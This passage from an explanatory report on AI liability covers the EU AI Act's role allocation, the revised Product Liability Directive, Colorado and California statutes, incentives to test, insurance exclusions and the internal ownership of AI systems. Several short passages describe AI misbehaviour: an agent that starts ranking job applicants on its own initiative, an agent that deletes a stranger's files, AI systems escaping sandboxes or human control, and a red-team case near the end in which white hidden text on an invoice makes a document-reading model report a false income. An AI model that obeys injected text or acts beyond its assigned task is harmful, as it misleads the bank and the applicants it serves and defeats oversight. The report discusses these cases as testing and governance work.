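The original provider then stops being the provider of that specific system, but it has to help its successor. The 2026 amendments specify that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. However, a provider owes no help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough, and the new provider would then have to certify a system without any right to learn about its weak points.

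Suppose a software vendor licenses a general-purpose language model from a large developer, fine-tunes it on 40,000 old job applications, and sells the result as a tool that scores applicants. A supermarket chain buys the tool to decide whom to interview.

| Party | Role under the AI Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of the general-purpose model | Document the model; give the vendor the information it needs to build on it; agree in writing what access and help it will supply |
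| Vendor | Provider of the high-risk hiring system | Meet the technical requirements; assess conformity; register the system; correct faults |
| Supermarket | Deployer | Follow the instructions; appoint competent overseers; monitor; keep logs; inform applicants, affected workers and workers' representatives |

The vendor is a provider regardless of Article 25, because it developed a hiring system and sells it under its own name. The article matters if the supermarket changes something. If the supermarket retrains the tool on its own records of which employees stayed longest, it may have made a substantial modification. If it instead sets up an ordinary office chatbot to score applicants, it has changed the chatbot's purpose and takes on every duty in the vendor's row. A personnel manager who pastes CVs into a chatbot and asks for a ranking is unlikely to realise that she may be making her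 employer a provider.

Fine-tuning could also make the vendor the provider of a new general-purpose model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) says the Act does not specify when this happens, and uses a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes the test as a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If the original training took 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, the vendor's fine-tuning would need about 10²⁴ to reach that threshold. Training on 40,000 job applications takes a tiny fraction of that, so the developer almost certainly remains the provider of the model.

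Article 25 requires a written agreement between the developer and the vendor. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements.

### The delay and its side effect

Most of these duties were due to apply to hiring and credit systems from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed them because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and that enforcement began a year later. In the hiring example, the model developer must therefore already meet its documentation duties, while the vendor's and the supermarket's duties in the table will not apply for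 another year.

The amendments also clarify a grace period. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the rules start, it can keep selling the same design without meeting them. A significant change to the design ends the exemption. The vendor could launch its tool in November 2027 and sell it unaltered for years. If it then discovered that the tool scored women lower, a small correction might preserve the exemption, but a significant redesign would trigger all the provider duties. Discrimination law would still give the vendor a reason to fix the tool, but the grace period would discourage a redesign.

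AI agents pose a different problem because the Act ties duties to a system's intended purpose and to fixed roles. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the Act assumes a system with clear boundaries and a fairly stable level of risk. They describe an Anthropic experiment in which the company's model Claude ran an office vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but this evidently did little to predict its performance at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation.

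Article 25 is also hard to apply to agents. An employer that tells an office agent to rank applicants has changed the agent's purpose. But if the employer only tells the agent to deal with the recruitment inbox, and it starts ranking applicants on its own initiative, it is much less clear that any company has modified anything.

### Compensation for defective software

The AI Act aims to prevent harm and does not give victims damages. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, covers compensation. It replaces rules from 1985 but keeps strict liability.

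The main change for AI is that software now counts as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or on a distant server. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity remains exempt. For example, if an app recommends the wrong insulin dose and a user ends up in hospital, she can claim against the company that made the app without first having to argue that the app is a product.

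She can also sue the maker of a defective component, which might be the developer of the underlying AI model. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer. If the product comes from outside the EU, she can sue the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative or, if there is neither, the firm that stores and ships it. A distributor can be liable if it does not identify one of these companies, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. Some online marketplaces can be liable in the same way. A hospital that only uses the app cannot be sued under these rules, so a patient who blames the hospital needs another kind of claim.

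Manufacturers remain responsible for defects that arise after the sale while the software is still under their control, including defects caused by an update or by the lack of a necessary safety update. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it was defective. This would make it harder for the manufacturer of Matthias's self-adjusting lift to avoid liability by pointing out that the lift had changed its own settings. Manufacturers still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict it.

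Proving a defect inside a large model would be beyond most patients. The Directive gives them two kinds of help, which Hogan Lovells summarise in *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*: access to evidence and presumptions that the defendant can rebut. Once a claimant has presented enough to make her claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if

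- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence,
- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use.

The court also presumes causation if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from that defect. In very complex cases, if the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving a defect or causation despite disclosure, the court presumes it once she shows that it is likely. The patient would not have to explain how the model arrived at the dose, but she would have to show more than that she used the app and fell ill.

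The presumption about safety requirements links the two EU laws, because a court may presume a product defective if its provider breaks a relevant AI Act requirement. Postponing the AI Act has therefore temporarily weakened the Directive. Until the high-risk requirements apply, a claimant can rely on this presumption only where another safety law, such as the rules on medical devices, already covers the system.

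If both the app company and the model developer are liable, their liability is joint and several, and the one that pays can seek a contribution from the other under national law.

The Directive covers only certain losses. Covington (2025) note that these now include psychological harm and property damage of any amount. People can also claim for the destruction or corruption of data that they did not use professionally. The Directive does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so the plumber who lost a contract and the applicant whom the supermarket never interviewed would both get nothing.

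All 27 member states must turn the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December, a date that a correction in May 2026 moved by one day, as Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* explains. In June 2026 only about a third of the states had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Presumably fewer had passed a final law. Delay matters to victims because they generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company if the state has not turned it into national law. In a state that misses the deadline, they would have to rely on the old national law, which judges must interpret in line with the Directive as far as the old law's wording allows.

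### The liability law that the EU abandoned

In September 2022 the European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, which covered claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. If a defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, courts could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach caused the AI's harmful output or its failure to produce an output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement among lawmakers. Axel Voss, who was steering the proposal through the European Parliament, opposed the withdrawal.

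The people who lose most from this are those the Product Liability Directive leaves out, including applicants who suffer discrimination, borrowers with purely financial losses, companies, and anyone whose complaint is against a deployer. They have to use national fault rules, which differ on who must prove what. EU discrimination law helps some of them because it already shifts part of the burden of proof to the employer. It does not help the plumber, because an irregular income is not a protected characteristic.

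The abandoned proposal would not have guaranteed her compensation either. She would still have had to show that the bank or the software firm was at fault and that national law allowed damages for her kind of loss. It would mainly have helped her establish causation, the step where the inner workings of a model are hardest to explain.

### California and Colorado

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it autonomously caused the harm a plaintiff alleges. Such a rule would bar the airline's argument in *Moffatt*, as the tribunal summarised it.

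AB 316 does not make anyone liable, however. The plaintiff still has to prove an ordinary claim such as negligence, and defendants can dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault. A developer cannot argue that the agent acted by itself, but it can argue that no reasonable company could have foreseen what the agent did. In many cases those two arguments will rest on much the same evidence.

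Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* sets out how to divide responsibility for AI failures. It became law in May 2026, replacing the state's earlier AI act, and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, education, health care and essential public services.

Section 6-1-1707 covers lawsuits under the state's discrimination laws. Developers and deployers may both be liable, and the court divides fault between them. If a rejected applicant wins $200,000 and the court puts 75 per cent of the fault on the employer and 25 per cent on the vendor, their shares are $150,000 and $50,000. The section leaves joint and several liability in place where existing law permits it, but does not create it.

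The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. If an employer uses a staff-scheduling program to reject applicants, the program's developer is not liable. But any one of these conditions is enough, so a vendor whose brochure promises to find the best candidates probably could not avoid liability by forbidding use in hiring in its contract. This is stricter than the EU exception that lets an original provider avoid the duty to help its successor by ruling out high-risk uses.

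Developers must also describe to deployers the system's intended uses, known harmful uses, categories of training data and known limitations. They must provide instructions for monitoring and human review, and notify deployers of material updates. These duties address the gap in knowledge between the two companies. Reed and colleagues argue for similar regulation, in which the organisation using the AI stays primarily responsible but the rules also reflect what each supplier contributed, knew and could have prevented.

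The new act gives individuals fairly modest rights. After an adverse decision, the deployer has 30 days to explain what role the tool played. The person can then ask for a human to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Only the attorney general can enforce these disclosure and review duties, and until 2030 the office must normally give a company 60 days to fix any fixable violation. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post.

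The act also gives individuals no new right to sue. An applicant must sue under an existing discrimination law, and courts may have to decide whether that law covers a software vendor that never employed her, as the judge in *Mobley v. Workday* had to do under federal law.

### Bills for harm without a careless user

Dividing fault compensates a victim only if someone was at fault. If an agent deletes a stranger's files even though its developer, deployer and user all took reasonable care, the stranger has no negligence claim. AB 316 would not help, because it removes a defence without creating a claim.

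Two proposed state laws, New York's S8833 and Rhode Island's H8052, would address this situation by making the developer liable when no user or intermediary was at fault. The stranger could then recover damages from the developer for having built the agent, even if the developer had not been careless.

If the developer were liable only when no one else was at fault, it would have a strong reason to look for a mistake by the user or by a company in between, such as a vague instruction or a setting left at its default. The stranger could then face a long argument about the conduct of people she has never met. If she lost that argument, she would be left to sue a user who may have little money.

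### What contracts can and cannot move

Statutes determine whom the victim can sue, but the companies in the supply chain often decide by contract who bears the final cost. They mainly use indemnities and liability caps. The caps limit what one company can claim from another and are often tied to the fees paid over a year.

Contracts matter most when the only party harmed is another business. Clyde & Co imagine a retailer whose AI system badly underestimates demand for a popular product before Christmas. Nobody is injured, so product liability is irrelevant, and the retailer has to rely on its contract with the supplier. If it loses £5 million and the contract caps claims at £200,000, it bears the other £4.8 million. The developer of the underlying model may also have excluded liability for the customer's particular use, leaving the deployer responsible for testing and supervision.

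English law limits contract terms that exclude or cap liability. A business cannot exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. Many other exclusions, including those in a supplier's standard terms, must be reasonable. Courts often accept a cap as reasonable when both parties are large companies with lawyers.

An injured outsider is in a stronger position because she never agreed to the contract. Under the Product Liability Directive, companies cannot use contract terms to limit or exclude their liability to her. Suppose the insulin app's maker pays a patient €500,000 for harm that began with a defect in the model it licensed, and its contract with the model developer caps claims at €60,000. If national law upholds the cap, the patient still receives the full amount, but the app maker recovers only €60,000 from the developer and bears the other €440,000, even though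 the developer made the mistake.

The Directive expressly allows some of this bargaining. A manufacturer can agree not to seek reimbursement from a small or very small company that makes a software component. This protects start-ups from ruinous claims, but the company best placed to fix the component may then pay nothing if that component fails.

Colorado allows much less. It voids any term in a contract between a developer and a deployer that would indemnify either of them for its own part in a discriminatory decision, so the vendor in the earlier example could not make the employer refund its $50,000. A developer can still enforce an indemnity if it supplied the required documentation and its customer used the tool for something the developer had not intended or sold it for.

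The ban stops a powerful vendor from using its standard terms to undo the court's division of fault. It doesn't stop the vendor from raising prices to cover expected claims, and the act expressly allows companies to insure against them. The ban's effect on an ordinary liability cap is less clear. The act otherwise leaves commercial terms alone, but a cap that in effect held one party harmless for its own discrimination might also be void.

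The value of a valid indemnity depends on whether the company that gave it can pay. Clyde & Co point out that one defect in a widely used model can produce thousands of claims at once. A small vendor that has promised to cover every hospital using its diagnostic tool could probably afford a single claim. But if the same fault appears in fifty hospitals in the same month, most of them will have to pay their patients and then seek repayment alongside the vendor's other creditors.

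## How liability changes the incentive to test

The rules that determine who pays for an AI failure also affect whether anyone looks for the fault beforehand. A developer that expects to pay has a reason to spend money on prevention, including testing. But it may also fear that a bad test result will be shown to a jury.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Economists and lawyers often start with the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply and effectively. If that party has to pay for the harm, it will prevent the harm whenever prevention costs less. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, treat the least-cost avoider idea as a foundational principle of tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, but they warn that people will disagree about how to apply it to AI.

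Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of an AI system that produces plausible but false medical information, which a user relies on. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious about medicine. The deployer could have added warnings, the platform that distributed the answer could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. It is hard to say which precaution would cost least. As rough defaults, Curl and Rozenshtein suggest holding developers and deployers liable for unpredictable failures, and users liable for deliberate misuse. For output that is harmful in any context, such as child sexual abuse material, they suggest that joint and several liability may be appropriate.

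The principle works best when one party's precaution can replace another's, and with testing it often can't. The software firm in the plumber's case could have tested its model a single time on behalf of all the banks that bought it, but only the bank knew how many of its customers were self-employed. The cheapest way to prevent the refusals may have been for both to test.

### When a test is worth its cost

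The Hand formula comes from a 1947 case in which the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner had been careless after the barge broke loose in New York harbour. He reasoned that an owner is careless for not taking a precaution if its burden (B) is smaller than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L), or B < P × L. Most precautions only reduce a risk, so it is more useful to compare the cost of a precaution with how much it lowers the expected loss.

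Suppose an AI system has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing $10 million of harm, an expected loss of $200,000. Red-teaming it would cost $60,000 a year and halve the chance. This would reduce the expected loss by $100,000, which is more than the test costs, so reasonable care requires the test. The liability rule determines whether a developer that cares only about money will run it.

| Rule | Developer's expected yearly cost without testing | With testing | Does it test? |
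|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, developer bears the whole loss | $200,000 | $160,000 | Yes |
| Strict liability, developer bears half | $100,000 | $110,000 | No |
| Negligence, developer bears half, courts always notice missing tests | $100,000 | $60,000 | Yes |
| Negligence, developer bears half, courts notice half the time | $50,000 | $60,000 | No |

A developer may bear only half the loss from an accident because some victims never sue or because another company pays the rest. Under strict liability, a $60,000 test would then save it only $50,000. Negligence can restore the incentive because a developer that tests properly owes nothing for accidents that still happen. For this to work, courts would have to notice a missing test more than 60 per cent of the time. Larger damages could in theory make up for poor detection, but Curl and Rozenshtein cite deterrence research that found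 the certainty of punishment matters far more than its severity.

The need to prove causation weakens the incentive further. Testing prevents half of the accidents in this example, so when an untested system hurts someone, there is exactly a 50% chance that a test would have prevented the harm. Victims must usually prove that this was "more likely than not". If courts applied that standard strictly, every victim would lose, and the developer would pay nothing for failing to test.

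The law professor Gabriel Weil uses a similar difficulty to argue for strict liability. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), replies that American courts often relax the requirement to prove causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States*, Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. In the example, this inference would restore most of the developer's incentive to test, but a developer cannot be sure in advance that a court will allow it.

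### Should the developer or the professional pay for hallucinations?

Testing by the developer is often one of two safeguards, because the professional who uses the system can also check its answers. A rule that encourages one safeguard can weaken the other. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models this problem mathematically for hallucinations, which are false outputs that the system presents with confidence.

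In one version of their story, a doctor chooses between a safe treatment and a risky one. If the risky treatment goes well, she benefits. If it goes badly, it harms the patient by more than she would have gained. She can buy a recommendation from an AI system, whose "accuracy" is the probability that it uses sound information. When it does, its recommendation is right. Otherwise it hallucinates, and its recommendation is right half the time. A system with 60 per cent accuracy is therefore right 80 per cent of the time.

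The doctor can pay to check the recommendation, which exposes some hallucinations but never raises a false alarm. The developer can pay to improve accuracy, but buyers see only the general state of the technology, not what this developer has spent. If the patient is harmed, the doctor's reputation suffers no matter who pays the damages. The model assumes both parties can pay the damages in full. The paper calls the doctor the "operator", although she uses the system professionally and does not run it.

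If the doctor is liable, she checks the AI's recommendation whenever checking is worthwhile, and she makes good treatment decisions. But the developer spends nothing on accuracy, because buyers can't see the improvement and so won't pay more for it. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, though less than is ideal. The doctor may then follow a favourable recommendation without checking it, since the developer would pay for any harm.

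For risky activities that would not be worthwhile without the AI's advice, operator liability can be better than developer liability only if it leads the doctor to check that advice and the technology's baseline accuracy is in a middle range. If the baseline is very low, nobody uses the system under either rule. If it is high, checking is no longer worth the effort, and developer liability is better because only it leads to further improvement. In the paper's numerical example, operator liability is better when the unimproved system's recommendations are right roughly 57 to 83 per cent of the time. For less risky activities, developer liability is always better.

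De Chiara and colleagues also find that a doctor who gets better at catching hallucinations can end up with a less accurate system, because the developer relies on her to catch them. Splitting the damages encourages the doctor to check but gives the developer less reason to invest. They also consider making the developer liable only if the doctor checked. With that option available, making the doctor solely liable can be best only if her reputation matters little and a court cannot verify what her check revealed.

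The model's most useful result for testing policy is that operator liability would give both parties the right incentives if doctors could observe the system's true accuracy, because they would pay more for a better system. Publishing credible test results might have some of the same effect. But the model has not been compared with the behaviour of real doctors, who may trust a fluent answer too much even when they are liable for it.

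### Why a developer might prefer not to know

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for lawsuits over foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other systems are built. But he concludes that liability after the fact is "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse" as a way to govern frontier AI. Developers have the leading expertise and much of the information, and some of the worst risks, such as AI systems escaping human control or helping people make biological weapons, are still poorly understood. Society therefore relies on developers to discover these risks, while the threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose them.

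A red-team report may help a victim prove in court that the developer's system caused the harm. It may also show that the developer knew about the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. In the first row of the table above, testing saves the developer $40,000 a year. The chance of an accident after testing is 1 per cent, so a report that adds $4 million to the expected award cancels that saving.

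The legal risk of testing comes mostly from faults that a developer finds but doesn't fix. A developer that finds a fault and removes it can make a good case to a jury. But many faults in AI models are hard to remove completely, so even a conscientious developer may release a model with many documented weaknesses.

The same incentive can affect how a developer releases a model. If customers use it through the developer's own servers, the logs may later provide evidence that an attacker used it. If the developer takes the riskier option of publishing the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, victims of a cyberattack may never be able to show which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan notes that negligence law partly counteracts this incentive, because a jury might find that choosing the riskier release was itself careless.

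Testing can also help a defendant. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. Like Michael Lines, they say OpenAI rushed its safety testing, and they add that its chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. OpenAI answers that it tested the model thoroughly, including on mental health, and that the model passed. These are the parties' accounts, but both sides evidently think a record of careful testing would help the defence.

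It is hard to say how strongly the fear of creating evidence affects AI developers. Ramakrishnan relies mainly on economic reasoning and on scholarship about toxic substances, whose manufacturers could rationally decide that testing was against their interests. He does not measure how AI companies behave, and he accepts that self-interest is not their only motive. Other legal duties can also force information out, since companies that sell shares to the public must disclose serious risks. Anthropic's filing to go public described extraordinary risks from its models at length, according to the business law professor Deven Desai in The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026). Desai thinks such admissions would strengthen lawsuits against AI companies.

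### Making ignorance more expensive

One reply to this worry is that ignorance is already a poor defence. Negligence law covers what a company should have known as well as what it did know, so a court can treat a failure to test as a breach. This works well for an obvious test, such as the one that would have protected the plumber, but less well for a new kind of risk, where nobody outside the company knows which test it should have run.

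Legislatures could also raise the price of not looking. Ramakrishnan suggests several possible penalties:

- Extra damages, on top of compensation, for a developer that did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm.
- Extra damages for a developer that did not hire competent, independent investigators.
- Personal liability for directors and officers if a developer without such investigators causes a catastrophe.
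- Penalties or personal liability after a catastrophe that a precaution already in use at a comparable developer might have prevented.

He thinks these ideas deserve consideration but doubts they would be enough. They all depend on someone first establishing that the developer wrongfully caused the harm, which is harder if the developer has avoided collecting evidence.

A safe harbour would instead reward testing by protecting a company from some kinds of liability if it meets certain conditions. In the worked example, a developer that passed the required test would pay $60,000 and owe nothing more, without having to guess what a jury would consider reasonable. But the victims of any accidents that still happened would get nothing, and developers would have a reason to look for the weakest test that qualified.

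A narrower rule could limit the use of test reports as evidence rather than shield the company from liability. Under a similar rule in American federal courts, a victim generally cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent, partly because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. That rule does not cover a test report written before the accident. Extending it to such reports would reduce the legal risk of testing for developers, but victims would lose some of their best evidence that a company knew about a danger and did nothing.

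Mandatory testing removes developers' option to avoid looking for risks. Ramakrishnan now argues that the law must require frontier developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and must empower independent parties to check that they do it properly. In a 2024 newspaper article, he had argued that prescriptive regulation might be premature and that lawmakers should build on tort law instead. He says he changed his mind because highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging. His proposal depends on the outside checks because developers with a duty to test could still do it half-heartedly.

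### The debate over strict liability

Desai supports strict liability and argues that some AI systems fit the rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. The rule goes back to *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), in which an English court held that a person who keeps something likely to cause harm if it escapes is liable for the natural consequences of its escape. An AI system that breaks out of a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software, seems a close match. But the rule does not cover activities in common use, so it is a poor fit for an ordinary chatbot, though perhaps a better one for an experimental system that few people can use.

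Weil argues more generally that if current science can't predict or prevent a model's behaviour, a court can't point to a missing precaution. His argument resembles Hawthorne's worry about agents that do damage despite reasonable care.

Ramakrishnan disagrees, because releasing a model despite a substantial remaining risk can itself be careless. American courts have said the same about selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. This is a good answer to the claim that negligence cannot cover such cases, but a victim may still struggle to afford the experts needed to prove carelessness. He therefore proposes that a clear malfunction, such as a chatbot encouraging a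 user's suicide, should be enough to get a negligence claim to a jury without further evidence of carelessness.

His main objection to strict liability is that developers do not receive all the benefits of their models. A model that finds flaws in software may help a few attackers and many more defenders. If the developer has to pay for every attack the model aids but earns nothing from most of the attacks the model prevents, the developer may withhold a model that would do more good than harm. A court applying a negligence standard can take the wider benefits into account.

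An article on the legal site Lawfare favours negligence for another reason: it examines the conduct of the people who build AI, while strict and product liability focus on the technology. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* is sceptical of lawsuits over software in general, partly because lawyers have struggled to say what standard of care a developer should meet.

That uncertainty matters for testing. Negligence gives developers a strong reason to run the tests a court would expect, but less reason to invent new ones. A strictly liable developer has a reason to look for any test that saves it more than it costs, including new ones. But as the worked example shows, strict liability creates this incentive only if the developer bears most of the loss.

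### Losses larger than a company can pay

A company cannot lose more than it owns, so damages beyond that amount do not deter it any further. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets that can choose between three safety programmes for a model that might cause $200 billion of damage. The table shows how each programme would affect the developer under strict liability.

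| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Developer's expected liability | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

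The comprehensive programme is by far the best for society, but the developer does best with the basic one. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives the developer a significant incentive to do more, since a careful developer may escape liability altogether. His figures support this only for the advanced programme. If courts require that programme, the developer can spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is better than the basic programme's total of $60 million. The comprehensive programme costs $200 million, twice the expected liability of a developer that takes no precautions, so a developer that counts only its own money would not adopt it even if courts required it. This strengthens his case for regulation before harm occurs.

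Liability can even make a struggling company more reckless. A developer that learns it has caused a harm it cannot afford to pay for may gamble on a risky but profitable product before the case reaches judgment. It would do so because success might save the company and it has little left to lose. Ramakrishnan worries that a frontier developer in this position would race even faster to build more powerful AI.

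Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes punitive damages for near misses. If a system does limited harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court would make the company pay for the risk as well as the harm, while the company can still afford to. This would give developers a reason to care about disasters too large to compensate. But courts would have to estimate how much worse the accident could have been, and developers would have another reason not to document near misses.

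### What insurance adds

Insurance can compensate victims when the company can't pay, but its effect on testing depends on how the premium is set. If the developer in the first example buys full cover at a flat premium, it gains nothing by spending $60,000 on tests, because the insurer keeps the savings. If the insurer can verify the tests and lowers the premium by $100,000, the developer will run them. An insurer could also refuse to cover an untested system.

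For now, the trade press mostly describes insurers becoming less willing to cover AI risks. In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude these risks from coverage. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November, exclusions were spreading through American general liability policies and errors and omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes.

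*Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a report which found that most insurers' policies did not mention AI and that the market had no clear standard. A company with such a policy may be covered, but it may also have to argue with its insurer after a claim.

Explicit exclusions can cause arguments too. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, also expects disputes over the new exclusions, and notes that businesses now use AI for tasks as ordinary as drafting marketing material and screening job applicants. If an employer's policy excludes any loss connected with AI, it might not cover a rejected applicant's discrimination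 claim, even though the employer bought the policy for exactly that kind of claim.

Insurers can reward testing only if they know which tests predict fewer losses. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP wants to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI risks, says insurers are removing AI coverage from policies faster than they are adding it. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), which reports her views, also states that standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92 per cent of AI incidents. Kenneally has a commercial interest in the problem, but if the figure is even roughly right, insurers cannot simply reuse their cybersecurity questionnaires.

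An insurer that excludes AI has little reason to ask about testing, since it does not expect to pay for AI failures. The exclusion leaves the company to bear the loss, which should give it more reason to test, but only if it knows about the exclusion. Kenneally says many companies have lost their cover without knowing it.

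## Naming responsible owners inside an organisation

A company that expects to pay for its AI failures still needs an employee who can act on a bad test result. In the accountability loop, the bank named its head of retail lending as the owner of its credit model. Listing her in a register has no effect unless the bank also gives her some power over the model.

### What makes someone an owner

The owner of an AI system needs the authority to switch it off, or refuse to launch it, without first persuading people whose bonuses depend on it. She needs to see the test results themselves, because the team that built the model may leave awkward failures out of its summary. She also needs a budget for fixes, or she will have to borrow engineers from another department and wait until they finish that department's own projects. Her decision to launch should be recorded with the date, her reasons and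 the risks she accepted, because many systems start as pilots and stay in use, and a year later nobody can say who approved them.

An outsider can learn little from a job title about an owner's power to delay or refuse a launch, so it is better to ask when the owner last used it. If she hasn't delayed a launch in five years, her systems may have been excellent, or she may know that she would be overruled.

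The person a company names as owner of an AI system can be too junior or too senior. A product manager who reports to the head of sales can't easily block a launch that the head of sales wants, while a chief executive whose company runs 300 AI systems will know almost nothing about any one of them. The best choice is usually the lowest-ranking person who can still refuse everyone who wants the launch. A committee is a poor substitute because each member can later say that the others decided.

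### Responsibility matrices and the three lines of defence

Suppose the bank wants to treat plumbers and market traders more fairly, so it adds a document reader to its credit model. Applicants upload their invoices, a language model from the software firm works out their income, and the credit model uses that figure.

Many companies divide work using a responsibility matrix, often called a RACI matrix, short for responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. Several people can be responsible, which means doing the work, but only one should be accountable, which means answering for the result.

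| Task | Does the work | Answers for it | Consulted first | Told afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build and repair the reader | Credit-systems team, software firm | Head of retail lending | Model risk department | Loan officers |
| Attack it before launch | Red team in the model risk department | Head of retail lending | Credit-systems team | Software firm |
| Decide whether to launch | Head of retail lending | Head of retail lending | Chief risk officer, lawyers | Board risk committee |
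| Watch it in use | Credit-systems team | Head of retail lending | Loan officers | Model risk department |

The head of retail lending, in the second row, may have a conflict of interest. She has to make sure that the attack happens, but she also wants the product to launch, so she should not control what the testers write. The "three lines of defence" model deals with this by separating the people who take a risk from the people who check it. The first line is the business that builds or uses the system, here retail lending and its credit-systems team. The second line, risk and compliance, sets the rules and challenges the first. The third line, internal audit, checks whether the other two do their jobs and reports to the board.

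In January a tester uploads a plumber's invoice with a line of white text on the white page telling the reader to report a monthly income of $9,000, and it does. The trick works on 14 of 20 invoices. The tester saves the files so others can repeat the attack, and rates the finding critical. Under the bank's rules, only the model risk department can lower that rating, and a critical finding blocks the launch until the owner deals with it in writing.

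The credit-systems team reproduces the attack and sends it to the software firm, which needs six weeks to fix the problem. The bank has advertised a launch date three weeks away. The head of retail lending can postpone, launch without the reader, or launch on time and have clerks compare every invoice with the payments into the applicant's account. She chooses to use clerks, which costs $8,000 a week. The chief risk officer agrees, provided the bank accepts no more applications than the clerks can check. If he had objected, the dispute would have gone to the board's risk committee with both views in writing.

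Her signed decision records the finding, the options she rejected, the remaining risk, the retest date, and the level of fraud at which she would withdraw the reader. When the fix arrives, the red team attacks again with new wording, since the fix may block only the known invoices. In the autumn, internal audit looks for evidence that the clerks made the comparisons.

The finding could have gone unaddressed at several points. If the tester had reported to the head of retail lending, the rating might have been lowered from "critical" to "medium" before anyone else read it. If the head of retail lending had no budget, she could not have paid for the clerks and might have felt that she had to accept the risk.

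Adopting the "three lines of defence" model doesn't guarantee clear responsibility or effective challenge. The UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in *Changing Banking for Good* (2013) that the model had given banks "a wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that the lines had blurred responsibility, and that risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people making money.

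### Rules that already require named people

The same commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Parliament responded with what became the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and later spread to most of the financial industry. A regulator must approve each senior manager before she takes the job. The firm must record each manager's responsibilities, and a large firm must also keep a map showing how they fit together. If the firm breaks a rule in her area, the regulator can fine or ban her, provided it shows that she did not take the steps a person in her position could reasonably have taken.

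The regime has no separate post for AI. In a large bank, the chief operations officer is usually responsible for technology and the chief risk officer for model risk, while another senior manager may answer for the lending business. The bank therefore has to decide which of them owns the credit model.

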